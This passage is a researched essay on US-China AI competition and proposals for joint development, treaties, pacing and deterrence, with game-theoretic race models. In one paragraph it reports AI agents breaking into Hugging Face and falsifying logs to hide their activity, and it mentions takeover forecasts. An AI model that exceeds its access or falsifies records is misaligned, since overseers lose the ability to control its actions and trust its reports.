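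In one numerical example, a discovery is worth 0.9 a year to a state that has it alone and 0.45 to each state if both have it (the model's periods need not be years, but are easier to think of that way). The leader therefore loses 0.45 a year for every discovery it shares. Each side also loses an average of 0.25 a year to accidents for every state that does research, so the deal cuts each side's accident losses from 0.5 to 0.25. The first state to reach transformative AI gains 1 a year, and the other loses 4.

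With these numbers, the deal holds only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. If it is one ahead, the laggard has a good enough chance of overtaking to prefer a race. If it is three or more ahead, the leader expects to win anyway and stops sharing. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. If the loss from coming second is only 1 a year instead of 4, the leader won't share whatever the size of its lead, because it has less to fear from a race. Higher stakes can therefore make cooperation easier in this model.

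Whether the states race also depends on the everyday value of AI. If that value is low, a state that is far enough behind gives up without being offered anything. If it is very high compared with the harm from accidents, they race however large the gap between them, because both want every discovery for its own sake. The present looks uncomfortably like this second case, since ordinary AI products are already a huge business in both countries.

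If the leader paid the laggard in cash instead of sharing knowledge, the gap between them would grow each year until the laggard was too far behind to threaten a race, and the leader could stop paying. A laggard that foresaw this might refuse the money and start racing at once. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to threaten a race, but it also makes a breakdown in cooperation more dangerous, because the laggard would re-enter the race with everything it had received.

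Stafford and Trager find that the deal can sometimes hold even if the leader cannot see whether the laggard is doing secret research. A laggard has little reason to cheat if transformative AI is a long way off and its experiments are likely to cause serious accidents. It has more reason to cheat if the breakthrough seems close, which is also when the leader most needs the deal to hold.

Supporters of joint development cite the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which most states agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons and gained a right to peaceful nuclear technology. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, although about 40 could build them. The first drafts agreed between the Americans and Soviets contained only the ban. They added the promise to share peaceful technology because states close to having a bomb insisted on it. Sharing may have backfired, since some studies find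 that states given civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek weapons.

The treaty is weaker evidence about China. Many of the states that gave up the bomb were small or had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them, and Stafford and Trager accept that great powers would take fewer risks. Their deal also ends with the leader winning. Under the deal, an American president could offer China excellent medical and industrial AI, but China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence first and hope for good treatment afterwards. The model leaves out the option of attacking or sabotaging the leader, which a frightened government would consider.

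### A joint US-China laboratory

In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) propose merging a top American laboratory with a top Chinese one, such as OpenAI with DeepSeek, to form "OpenSeek", so that neither state leads. They think giving up advanced AI would sacrifice too much medicine, science and wealth. Unlike a warship, a model costs almost nothing to copy, so a leading state could bring its rival level immediately by sharing its model. Because either state could share a second-rate model and hide a better one, they propose making the joint laboratory the best in the world, so that neither has anything better to hide.

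Both governments would direct their AI investment to OpenSeek. It would build one base model and train it further into an American and a Chinese version, each suited to that country's politics and values. The two countries would also split the computing power for running the models roughly equally. A state with 10,000 times as much computing power as its rival could run 10,000 times as many copies, so having the same model would do little to reassure the rival.

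The plan is supposed to preserve the balance of power by letting both sides continue their military programmes with the same underlying AI. Because each state would have its own version, the two would not have to agree on whose values to use. But each version could be aligned with its own state and still harm people in the other, so neither would necessarily be Friendly in Yudkowsky's original sense. A hidden fault in the base model would probably be in both versions, and both armed forces would be relying on them.

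Goldstein and Salib give no rules for leaving. Since each country would have its own version, either could presumably leave and keep it. The two would then have equal software, and the one with more chips would soon pull ahead, so the plan depends mainly on the equal split of computing power. That split is also the part Washington is least likely to accept. The most advanced Nvidia chip that China could buy under licence in November 2026 was the second-tier H200, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

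Companies outside the merger are a further problem. If OpenAI joined OpenSeek and Anthropic later built something better on its own, the United States would be ahead again, and China would have given up one of its best laboratories for nothing. The governments could prevent this by limiting every other laboratory in both countries, but the proposal would then be much closer to a monopoly than to a merger.

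### A laboratory or a monopoly for the whole world

Many people who want a wider project call for a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, but they mean quite different things by it. Some Europeans mainly want a large public laboratory that could catch up with the American companies, whereas Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wants international research to make AGI as safe as possible.

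CERN offers a tested way to run a shared laboratory. Each member state has one vote on its council, and richer members pay more. Members can leave, as Spain did in 1969 before rejoining in 1983. CERN's founding convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results, which reassures outsiders. Particle measurements are harmless to publish, but publishing a very capable AI model would make it available to every army and criminal group. A CERN for AI would therefore have to keep its best models secret, and outsiders would have less reason to believe that it did no military work.

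CERN also does not stop anyone else from studying particles. A CERN for AI with no power over other projects might do good safety research, but companies and armed forces could keep racing to develop AI outside it.

Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed closing that gap in 2023 with a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. It would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would ban such work everywhere else, guard its site closely and share the benefits among themselves. Companies could still build narrower systems, and armies could presumably keep software that only steers a drone, but a military laboratory working on general AI would have to close.

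MAGIC deals with the race more thoroughly than the other proposals, but it depends on a worldwide ban. The paper deliberately leaves out how to make that ban politically possible or how to enforce it. If a large member left and restarted its own programme, the others would have to either force it to stop or speed up their own work. Members would also need a way to find secret projects.

### The Baruch Plan

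On 14 June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with an American plan to put a decisive technology, atomic energy, under a single world authority. The International Atomic Development Authority would own or manage everything that could lead directly to a bomb, starting with uranium mines, and would license and inspect all other atomic activities. Once these controls worked, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of the few it had and hand over its knowledge. States that broke the rules would face punishment, and no great power could use its veto to avoid it.

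Five days later, the Soviet Union proposed the same steps in the opposite order. Under its plan, which kept the veto, a treaty would ban the bomb, the United States would destroy its stockpile within three months, and the details of control would follow.

Each order left one side exposed. Under Baruch's, Soviet leaders would have opened their mines and factories to an authority full of America's friends while America still had the bomb. The Soviet order required the Americans to disarm before anyone could inspect Stalin's own bomb programme. The United States tested two more bombs in the Pacific that July, during the talks. When the UN's atomic energy commission voted on 30 December, ten members supported the American plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan failed without Soviet agreement.

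An AI agreement could easily stall at the same point. China might refuse to close its laboratories until it had a copy of the best American model, and the United States might refuse to hand one over until the laboratories had closed. Stafford and Trager's deal suggests a way to avoid this by trading in many small steps, so that neither side ever risks very much. Baruch's plan also had stages, but the Americans would have kept their bombs until late in the process.

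In some ways AI is a better candidate for joint control than the bomb was. Nobody has a superintelligence yet, so no state would have to give one up, and an American lead of several months is much less than a monopoly. In 1946 each side mainly feared the other. Unlike a bomb, an AI can act on goals of its own, and one that its makers cannot control threatens both sides.

Other differences make joint control harder. The American government owned its bombs and the factories that made them, but private companies own the leading AI models, and their shareholders would expect compensation. The authority could have counted and guarded uranium, but someone can carry a model out of the building on a few disks, and everyone who has a copy can use it.

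### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Official cooperation has so far been limited to talks, warnings and one or two promises, with no pooling of technology. President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to begin government talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva the following May. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the Americans sent technical experts, while the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that the delegations differed because Beijing saw the talks as a way to steady the whole relationship, but Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risks.

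In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Official AI talks did not resume for more than two years after the Geneva meeting. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, finds this delay remarkable given how fast AI was developing.

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to revive their countries' AI talks. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese Vice Premier, He Lifeng, held the first session that September, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Both men also lead their countries' trade negotiations, so the talks get senior attention, but a quarrel over tariffs or chips could easily disrupt them.

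The most practical result is the planned channel for AI incidents. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* recounts that the nearly 700 agents in the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident falsified logs to try to hide their activity. If a similar group of agents got into a Chinese power company, Beijing might mistake it for an American attack, and a quick call could prevent retaliation. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then need to agree on when to tell each other.

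Before the Shenzhen summit in November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). By the standards of Bucknall and colleagues, the incident channel is fairly easy for rivals to cooperate on, and testing is harder. The governments could begin with tests for false statements and leave tests of hacking ability until later.

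After the summit, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed there that humans should always take part in major military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the meeting includes this. The promise would also allow an officer to approve 50 targets a minute on a computer's recommendation, since the officer would be taking part in the decision, though hardly controlling it.

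None of this commits either country to developing AI with the other. Trump told the leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, and Bessent says that American laboratories must keep their lead. The Straits Times quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution as saying an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

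### Spying, concentrated power and speed

Critics of cooperation worry most about espionage. A Chinese scientist in a joint project could take American methods home, and an American could take Chinese ones. For safety research, choosing the right topics removes much of the danger. Former American officials quoted in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) say that talks also give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities.

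Goldstein and Salib go further and welcome leaks between the two countries, because their laboratory is meant to keep either from getting ahead. This reasoning is consistent, but it applies only to leaks between the two partners. A third state or a criminal group could also steal the model, and a laboratory with staff and data centres in two rival countries would be very hard to guard.

The most serious objection to MAGIC is that it concentrates power, since no competitor could restrain whoever controlled the consortium. The Acheson-Lilienthal report of early 1946, which Baruch later adapted, addressed a similar worry by proposing to spread atomic plants among many countries, so that a state that seized the plants on its own soil would still face others with plants of their own. MAGIC could likewise spread its data centres among its members and require several of them to approve any use of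 the model. That would protect members from one another, but not countries outside the consortium. OpenSeek has the same weakness, because India and Brazil might not feel much safer under two superpowers with a common AI than under one.

A joint project could also speed up AI development. OpenSeek would bring together the best researchers of both countries and the largest stock of computing power in the world, so it might reach superintelligence sooner than either country would alone. Stafford and Trager's deal is only a little better in this respect, since the leader never slows down. Supporters of a joint project reply that a project without rivals is freer to stop when a test result looks bad.

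Whether the joint project would stop depends on its voting rules. It would be reliably more cautious than a race only if each larger training run needed the consent of both governments, so that one worried government could halt the work. If stopping needed the consent of both, one impatient government could keep the work going. But requiring joint consent for each larger run would give China a veto over the most advanced American AI, which Trump is very unlikely to accept.

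## The view that the race must be slowed or stopped first

Advocates of restraint think that no independent laboratory, national programme or joint programme can make AI safe while a race is rapidly making it more powerful. They argue that making AI safe takes longer than making it powerful, so governments and companies have to slow or stop the race before any organised safety work can protect people.

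### From Bill Joy to a narrower ban

Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make humans an endangered species. He feared that small groups would one day need only knowledge to do as much harm as a nuclear bomb, particularly if the things they made could copy themselves. His remedy was relinquishment, which Dixon, in *Manifest Technology*, describes as voluntary and as covering both scientific investigation and the resulting technology.

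Joy was encouraged by the example of biological weapons, which the United States gave up on its own in 1969, before an international treaty banned them. But the treaty did not provide for inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts had first alarmed Joy, replied in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000) that the new technologies were inevitable, and called for ethical guidelines and oversight instead. Yudkowsky and McGinnis later objected that a ban would give the lead to whoever ignored it.

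Joy's successors ask people to give up much less than he did. Most would ban or delay superintelligence and leave ordinary AI legal, and many would lift the ban once researchers know how to build superintelligence safely. They also rely less on scientists' consciences and, like Hibbard in 2003, would have governments control the specialised chips that the most capable models need. A 2023 draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, took some of its principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

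### Why safety research could stay behind

Suppose AI reaches a new level of ability every six months, and researchers need nine months to learn how to make each level safe. After three years, AI has reached six new levels, and researchers know how to make four of them safe. If extra money cut the nine months to eight, they would still have covered only four and a half of the six. Slowing AI to one level every nine months would let safety research keep up without extra money.

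The numbers are invented, but there are good reasons to expect safety research to be slower. A company can quickly test whether a new training method makes a model better at programming by running the programs the model writes. Nobody has a similar test for how a model would behave once it was strong enough to resist correction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, add that nobody can adjust a model by hand to give it a particular goal. Developers haven't even solved the much easier problem of stopping users from tricking models into giving forbidden answers.

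AI also helps to build AI. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, the evaluation group METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR credited AI with much of the increase. AI could speed up safety research too, and several companies are counting on that. Scher and colleagues think it would be irresponsible to bet on it, because the first AGIs might not be able to solve the problem and stronger ones would be more dangerous to build. Researchers would also have no good reason to trust an AGI's advice on how to make AI trustworthy.

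Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, called in November for a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. Some politicians also accept the argument. The lawmakers behind three state laws on AI safety asked the leading laboratories to agree on a common pace until safety research has demonstrably overtaken the rush for more capable systems, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026).

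People who accept this case disagree about when to slow down. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time could barely act on their own. He compares using them to study alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models provide plenty of useful evidence, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Scher and colleagues want to stop sooner, because once somebody has trained a dangerous model, it can do harm just by running. Inspectors would then have to control how people use chips as well as how they train new models.

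The proposals for restraint differ in who acts and what they forbid.

| Form of restraint | Who acts | What it forbids | What happens to anyone who carries on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The United States and China, then other states | Large training runs, and research that leads towards superintelligence | Sanctions, then disruption of the project |
| Managed pace | Leading companies and their governments, later with China | Using a new model immediately to build the next one, and advancing without matching safety improvements | A regulator blocks the model |
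| Threat | Each rival state on its own | A bid for sole control of superintelligence | Sabotage, from hacking to physical attack |

### A treaty against superintelligence

Scher and colleagues work at MIRI, which once hoped to build Friendly AI itself. Their draft treaty defines superintelligence as any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so the draft limits the amount of computation instead. It counts floating-point operations, the single steps of arithmetic that make up a training run:

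- **Up to 10^22 operations**, anyone may train a model without permission.
- **Between 10^22 and 10^24**, a developer must hand over its code and data for review and use only approved techniques. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, must agree in writing before training starts.
- **Above 10^24**, the treaty bans training, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.
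- **For further training of an existing model**, the ban starts at 10^23.

DeepSeek's R1 model took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, four times the limit. People could keep using it, but nobody could train another on that scale. Scher and colleagues compare this with the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which obliged the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships. They chose a low limit partly because training methods improve, so a model trained with 10^24 operations in a few years would be more capable than one trained with the same number today.

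The treaty would also forbid anyone to keep more computing power outside a monitored site than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. Sixteen H100s were worth about $500,000 in 2025. Running nonstop at full speed, they would need two years to perform 10^24 operations but about a week to perform 10^22, so small secret experiments would still be possible.

Scher and colleagues dislike banning research but think the treaty would fail without a ban. The computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold a year. At that rate, in a little over four years, an ability that now takes 10^24 operations would take only 10^22. Inspectors would not be watching runs of that size, and eventually a home computer would be enough. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, which makes it easier to monitor them through interviews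 and whistleblowers.

The United States and China would have to agree on every major decision, and either could veto the technical body that runs the inspections. The halt would last until alignment researchers had years of proven success, which could take decades. That is stricter than most earlier plans. Several drafts compared in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) would let a joint laboratory continue above a limit of 10^23 or 10^24 operations, as MAGIC would.

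The draft has serious drawbacks. Scher and colleagues accept that America would lose its lead, that inspections might expose secrets, and that a government could abuse its power to track chips and researchers. They argue that on the present course, between one and ten people might end up controlling an aligned superintelligence, which would be far worse for freedom. This is convincing if superintelligence is near, but if it is fifty years away, countries would put up with the surveillance for little benefit. The draft's supporters admit that it has no chance of early adoption, so they propose starting with smaller steps such as sharing information.

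### A managed pace

Many people inside the AI companies want a way to slow AI development but disagree about when to use it. In July 2026, 1,171 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter that asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The letter doesn't call for a pause or a ban. It warns that AI may soon improve faster than people can understand or control it, and that competition discourages companies and countries from slowing down alone.

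The signatories range from Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to people who doubt the idea. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google considers deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful. He signed because he thinks a plan is better than a panicked response to a crisis.

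In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first and everyone would have to wait for its benefits. He wants a law that requires risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside each leading company. Two of the law's rules would slow development directly.

One measure is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a much more capable model to improve later ones. With a 60-day wait, a model finished on 1 March could do safety research immediately but could not help build its successor until the end of April. The wait is meant to prevent what Amodei calls full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without any human involvement or understanding.

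The other rule would let regulators block a model that passes a set capability level without a matching improvement in safety. If a model became much better at breaking into computer networks, for example, its developer would have to show that its safeguards had improved as much. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei would leave a qualified agency to set the levels and suggests no figures himself.

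The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI progress, wants a much longer delay. Its plan, described in Axios' *First look* (2026), would put off superintelligence until 2040. Eli Lifland, one of its researchers, supports Amodei's waiting period but would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research than have regulators judge each model's safety. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he says he thinks such judgements will be contested because the science of assessing risk is still poor. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then try very hard to reach an agreement with China. If China refused, the United States would resume, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead.

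### What a short delay achieves

Two companies have already voluntarily paused or postponed training. OpenAI paused its model training after its agents broke into Hugging Face, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic has postponed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January. No incident prompted the decision. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights. Amodei considers six weeks very substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

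Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, Anthropic's six-week postponement of its training run delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The delay is so short because Anthropic has not stopped its research. Its staff and AI systems can keep improving their methods in the meantime, so the training run will start later but with better ones.

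Waiting periods do more because they slow the research itself. Anthropic has said that it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland estimates that if it did this throughout the period of rapid progress, AI able to do all AI research would arrive about two weeks later, and AI able to do nearly all office work about four weeks later. A 60- to 90-day wait would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

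*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) finds that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Researchers would lose little during each wait because they could keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Four months is far less than the extra year or two Amodei hoped for. However, Gould and Bostock also used the AI Futures Project's model, so the two sets of estimates could share the same mistakes.

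Counting days of delay also leaves out how Anthropic uses the time. According to Diario TI, it has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, plans to move more than 100 others, and has found and fixed over 18,000 internal security problems. If this work prevents the theft of Anthropic's next model, it will have achieved more than the two or three days suggest. But outsiders can't verify much of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date, and that Anthropic itself decides when the model is safe enough to train.

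Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's racing to stay in front encourages others to race, even if Anthropic also encourages them to copy its safety practices. A delay by Anthropic would slow the whole field only if the others also waited.

### Restraint by threat

States might also restrain one another without an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, describe "mutual assured AI malfunction". The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because the other would destroy it in return. If a state tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the great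 powers are already in this position, because large data centres are easy to find and hard to defend.

A worried state could escalate in steps:

1. **Spying.** It finds out how close the rival project is to a breakthrough.
2. **Hidden sabotage.** It interferes with the project in ways that could pass for ordinary faults.
3. **Open cyberattack.** It disrupts the data centres or the systems that supply them, and makes no secret of why.
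4. **Physical attack.** It damages or destroys the data centres.
5. **Wider conflict.** It threatens or attacks targets unrelated to AI.

The threat is meant to work without anyone reaching the later steps. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to say in advance what they would do and when, to build data centres away from cities, and to let rivals see enough to recognise an ordinary project. They oppose an American Manhattan Project for AI because China would notice it and might attack it.

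Three RAND analysts, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, soon questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power retaliates after an obvious attack, but a state that wants to stop a superintelligence has to act first, on incomplete information. Suppose Norland fills a new data centre with chips. Norland may be training a shopping assistant or a system that will let it dominate Sudland, and the two look much the same from outside. If Sudland attacks too early, it may start a war over a harmless system. If it waits for proof, a fast intelligence explosion could be over before Sudland acts. Even after a successful attack, Norland might have copies of its model elsewhere, and its researchers would still know how to build another.

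History gives some support to both sides. Israel bombed a nuclear reactor in Iraq in 1981 without starting a wider war, but Iraq then expanded a secret weapons programme. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas the United States and China both have them.

Supporters of deterrence can reply that frightened governments will consider sabotage anyway, so they should know the limits beforehand. The same reasoning supports a treaty. Scher and colleagues propose one that sets a measurable limit on training, gives states a way to settle disputes, and lets them disrupt a forbidden project only if sanctions fail. States would then be less likely to start a war by mistake, because they could judge a rival by whether it had broken the limit instead of guessing at its intentions.

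### Whether rivals would carry on

Republican leaders in Washington, including Trump, argue that restraint would help China. MeriTalk's *Rep. Casar* reports that Brett Guthrie, a Republican congressman from Kentucky, ridiculed the idea that China would follow if America limited itself. Scher and colleagues agree that America could not do much alone. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and that if both countries paused, it might take a couple of years for somebody else to catch up.

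ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* is more optimistic because Chinese companies depend heavily on American progress. They distil American models, copy methods that have already worked, and buy training data once it gets cheaper. ChinaTalk estimates that without American companies to follow, they would trail by 13 or 14 months, about twice the current gap. If American companies held back each new model for six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of models to learn from, so the gap might hardly change.

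This reasoning works better for a slowdown than for a complete stop. If American companies stopped improving their models, Chinese companies could still catch up with the models already on sale and then continue alone, though more slowly. The United States could therefore probably sustain a slowdown of some months without China's agreement. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any American lead, and a delay of that length would need China to join. He expects an American pause to show Beijing that Washington is serious. The pause would also give up some of America's lead before China had promised anything, but America could resume development if talks with China failed.

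### Sacks and regulatory capture

David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, accuses the AI companies of seeking regulatory capture, meaning that they want to shape rules to protect themselves from competitors. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic* (2026) reports that in August 2026 he compared a proposed testing body to the DMV, the American driving licence office known for long queues, and predicted that China would win while new models waited in line.

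The following month Amodei and Altman called for a slower pace, and Sacks told them to "go ahead". Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) quotes his argument that Amodei's and Altman's companies have a duopoly on the most advanced AI and so can slow it down themselves. He saw no need for a new approval process, an exemption from competition law that would let them form a cartel, or inspections of companies behind them.

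Sacks is right that restraint can protect the companies already in front. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can easily pay for tests and inspectors. Amodei would apply his rules only to frontier companies, but a newcomer would have to obey them as soon as it caught up. MIRI's treaty would protect the leaders more, because people could keep using today's largest models while nobody was allowed to train a competitor.

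Sacks's advice to slow down voluntarily is less convincing. Each company would fear losing its customers to the other, which Axios describes as a prisoner's dilemma. Sacks suggests that they agree not to build superintelligence, but competition law might forbid such an agreement, which is why Amodei wants the government's support. Trump's criticism is also hard to reconcile with Sacks's claim that the rules are a scheme to enrich the companies. Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Even if the companies' motives are selfish, safety research may be too slow.

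### The proposed American ban

The strictest proposal in Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence, and pause the most advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had set safety rules. Casar also wants an enforceable treaty with China, and argues that an American pause would slow Chinese companies too. He rejects relying only on auditors paid by the companies, which partly addresses the worry about regulatory capture.

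The bill's definition of superintelligence is broad. According to WLRN, a summary of the bill included systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" as well as those able to dominate people. The first part of that definition would cover AGI, and the magazine Reason argued in November that the bill would criminalise AI that already exists. A rival bill, the Frontier Act, would ban nothing in advance but would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if it created an "imminent catastrophic risk".

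The ban has not become law, and Sanders and Casar would have to reintroduce it if it does not pass before the present Congress ends in early January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026). They could pass a ban in the House without Republican votes, but they are well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto, and Trump calls the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax".

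In November Casar said the new Congress should make a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority. Amodei also wants the law to prevent the extreme case, in which AI does this without any human involvement, so the narrower ban might attract some support from the companies.

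## How far competition lowers safety

Much of the case for slowing the race depends on the claim that competition makes developers less careful. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives the usual reason: AGI is quicker and easier to build without regard for safety, so a reckless developer may finish first. A careful programme would then have to give up either its care or its chance of winning, unless it had a long enough lead or its safety work took little time.

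### A model of two teams

Carl Shulman and Stuart Armstrong, who had written about a race between states in 2011, later worked out with the philosopher Nick Bostrom how long a lead a careful team needs. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) describe each team by three numbers:

- Capability measures how good the team is at building AI. It varies at random between zero and some maximum.
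- The safety level, which the team chooses, runs from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
- Enmity measures how much the team minds a rival's safe win. At 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The probability that this AI works safely equals the winner's safety level. Otherwise, it causes a disaster that harms everyone. Each team values winning safely at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 minus its enmity.

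Suppose full precautions take ten months, and each month adds 0.1 to the safety level. A lead of 0.2 in capability is then a two-month head start. Norland has this lead over Sudland, and both governments know it. Norland's safety level is s, and the enmity between the two countries is e.

1. Sudland can still win if it spends just over two months less on precautions than Norland, which means a safety level slightly below s − 0.2.
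2. Its AI would then work safely with a probability of about s − 0.2, so winning this way is worth about s − 0.2 to Sudland.
3. If Sudland lets Norland win, Norland's AI works safely with probability s. Sudland values that outcome at 1 − e, so losing is worth s(1 − e).
4. Sudland does better by undercutting Norland only if s − 0.2 is greater than s(1 − e), which means that s is greater than 0.2/e. Norland therefore chooses 0.2/e, or 1 if 0.2/e is more than 1.

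In general, the leader's safety level is the smaller of 1 and its lead divided by enmity, which is the formula Armstrong and colleagues give. With a lead of 0.2, it produces these results:

| Enmity | Norland's safety level | Time Norland spends on precautions | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 2 months | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 4 months | 0.6 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 10 months | 0 |

At enmity 0.5, for example, Sudland could win only with an AI that has a 20 per cent chance of working safely, which is worth 0.2. If it lets Norland win, it has a 40 per cent chance of an outcome it values at 0.5, which is also worth 0.2. Sudland gains nothing by hurrying, so Norland can spend four months on precautions even though its head start is only two months.

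A careful leader can therefore take full precautions if its lead is at least as long as the time they require multiplied by enmity. Epoch AI estimates that the average American lead over China is about seven months. Against a rival with an enmity of 1, that would allow about seven months of precautions. American companies are much closer to one another, so each has less time for precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues recommend reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects, and write that "Friendly teams make friendly AIs." This connects the two ideas that Hanson separated in 2008, since a friendly project is more likely to produce a friendly product. If Norland convinces Sudland that it would treat the losers well, Sudland has less reason to hurry, and Norland can spend longer making its AI safe.

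### Why knowing more can be dangerous

In the example, both governments knew exactly how far ahead Norland was. Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know only their own capability, and teams that don't know any team's capability, even their own. They thought the last case was close to the truth in 2013, when researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

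The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from their formulas, when enmity is 1 and capability varies between 0 and 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

With two teams, the danger rises as they learn more about their capabilities. A team that knows neither team's capability has an even chance of winning. It stays careful because cutting precautions slightly would improve that chance only slightly and make its AI more dangerous if it won. A team that knows only its own capability becomes reckless if it is weak, because it will probably lose otherwise. The winner is then reckless only if both teams are weak, which is fairly unlikely. When both teams' capabilities are public, two strong teams can be reckless too, because a small cut in precautions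 decides the race whenever they are close.

In this model, it is always safest for teams to know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. Publishing every team's capability is sometimes safer than letting each team know only its own. For example, if enmity is 0.5 and capability varies between 0 and 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67 per cent when capabilities are public and 78 per cent when they are private.

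Adding teams usually raises the risk of disaster. When capabilities are public, more teams make it more likely that somebody is close behind the leader. When no team knows even its own capability, more competitors lower each team's chance of winning, so each has less to lose by taking risks. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capabilities vary widely. More teams then make it more likely that at least one is capable enough to win without neglecting safety. If enmity is 0.5 and capability varies between 0 and 6, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 2.1 to 0.5 per cent.

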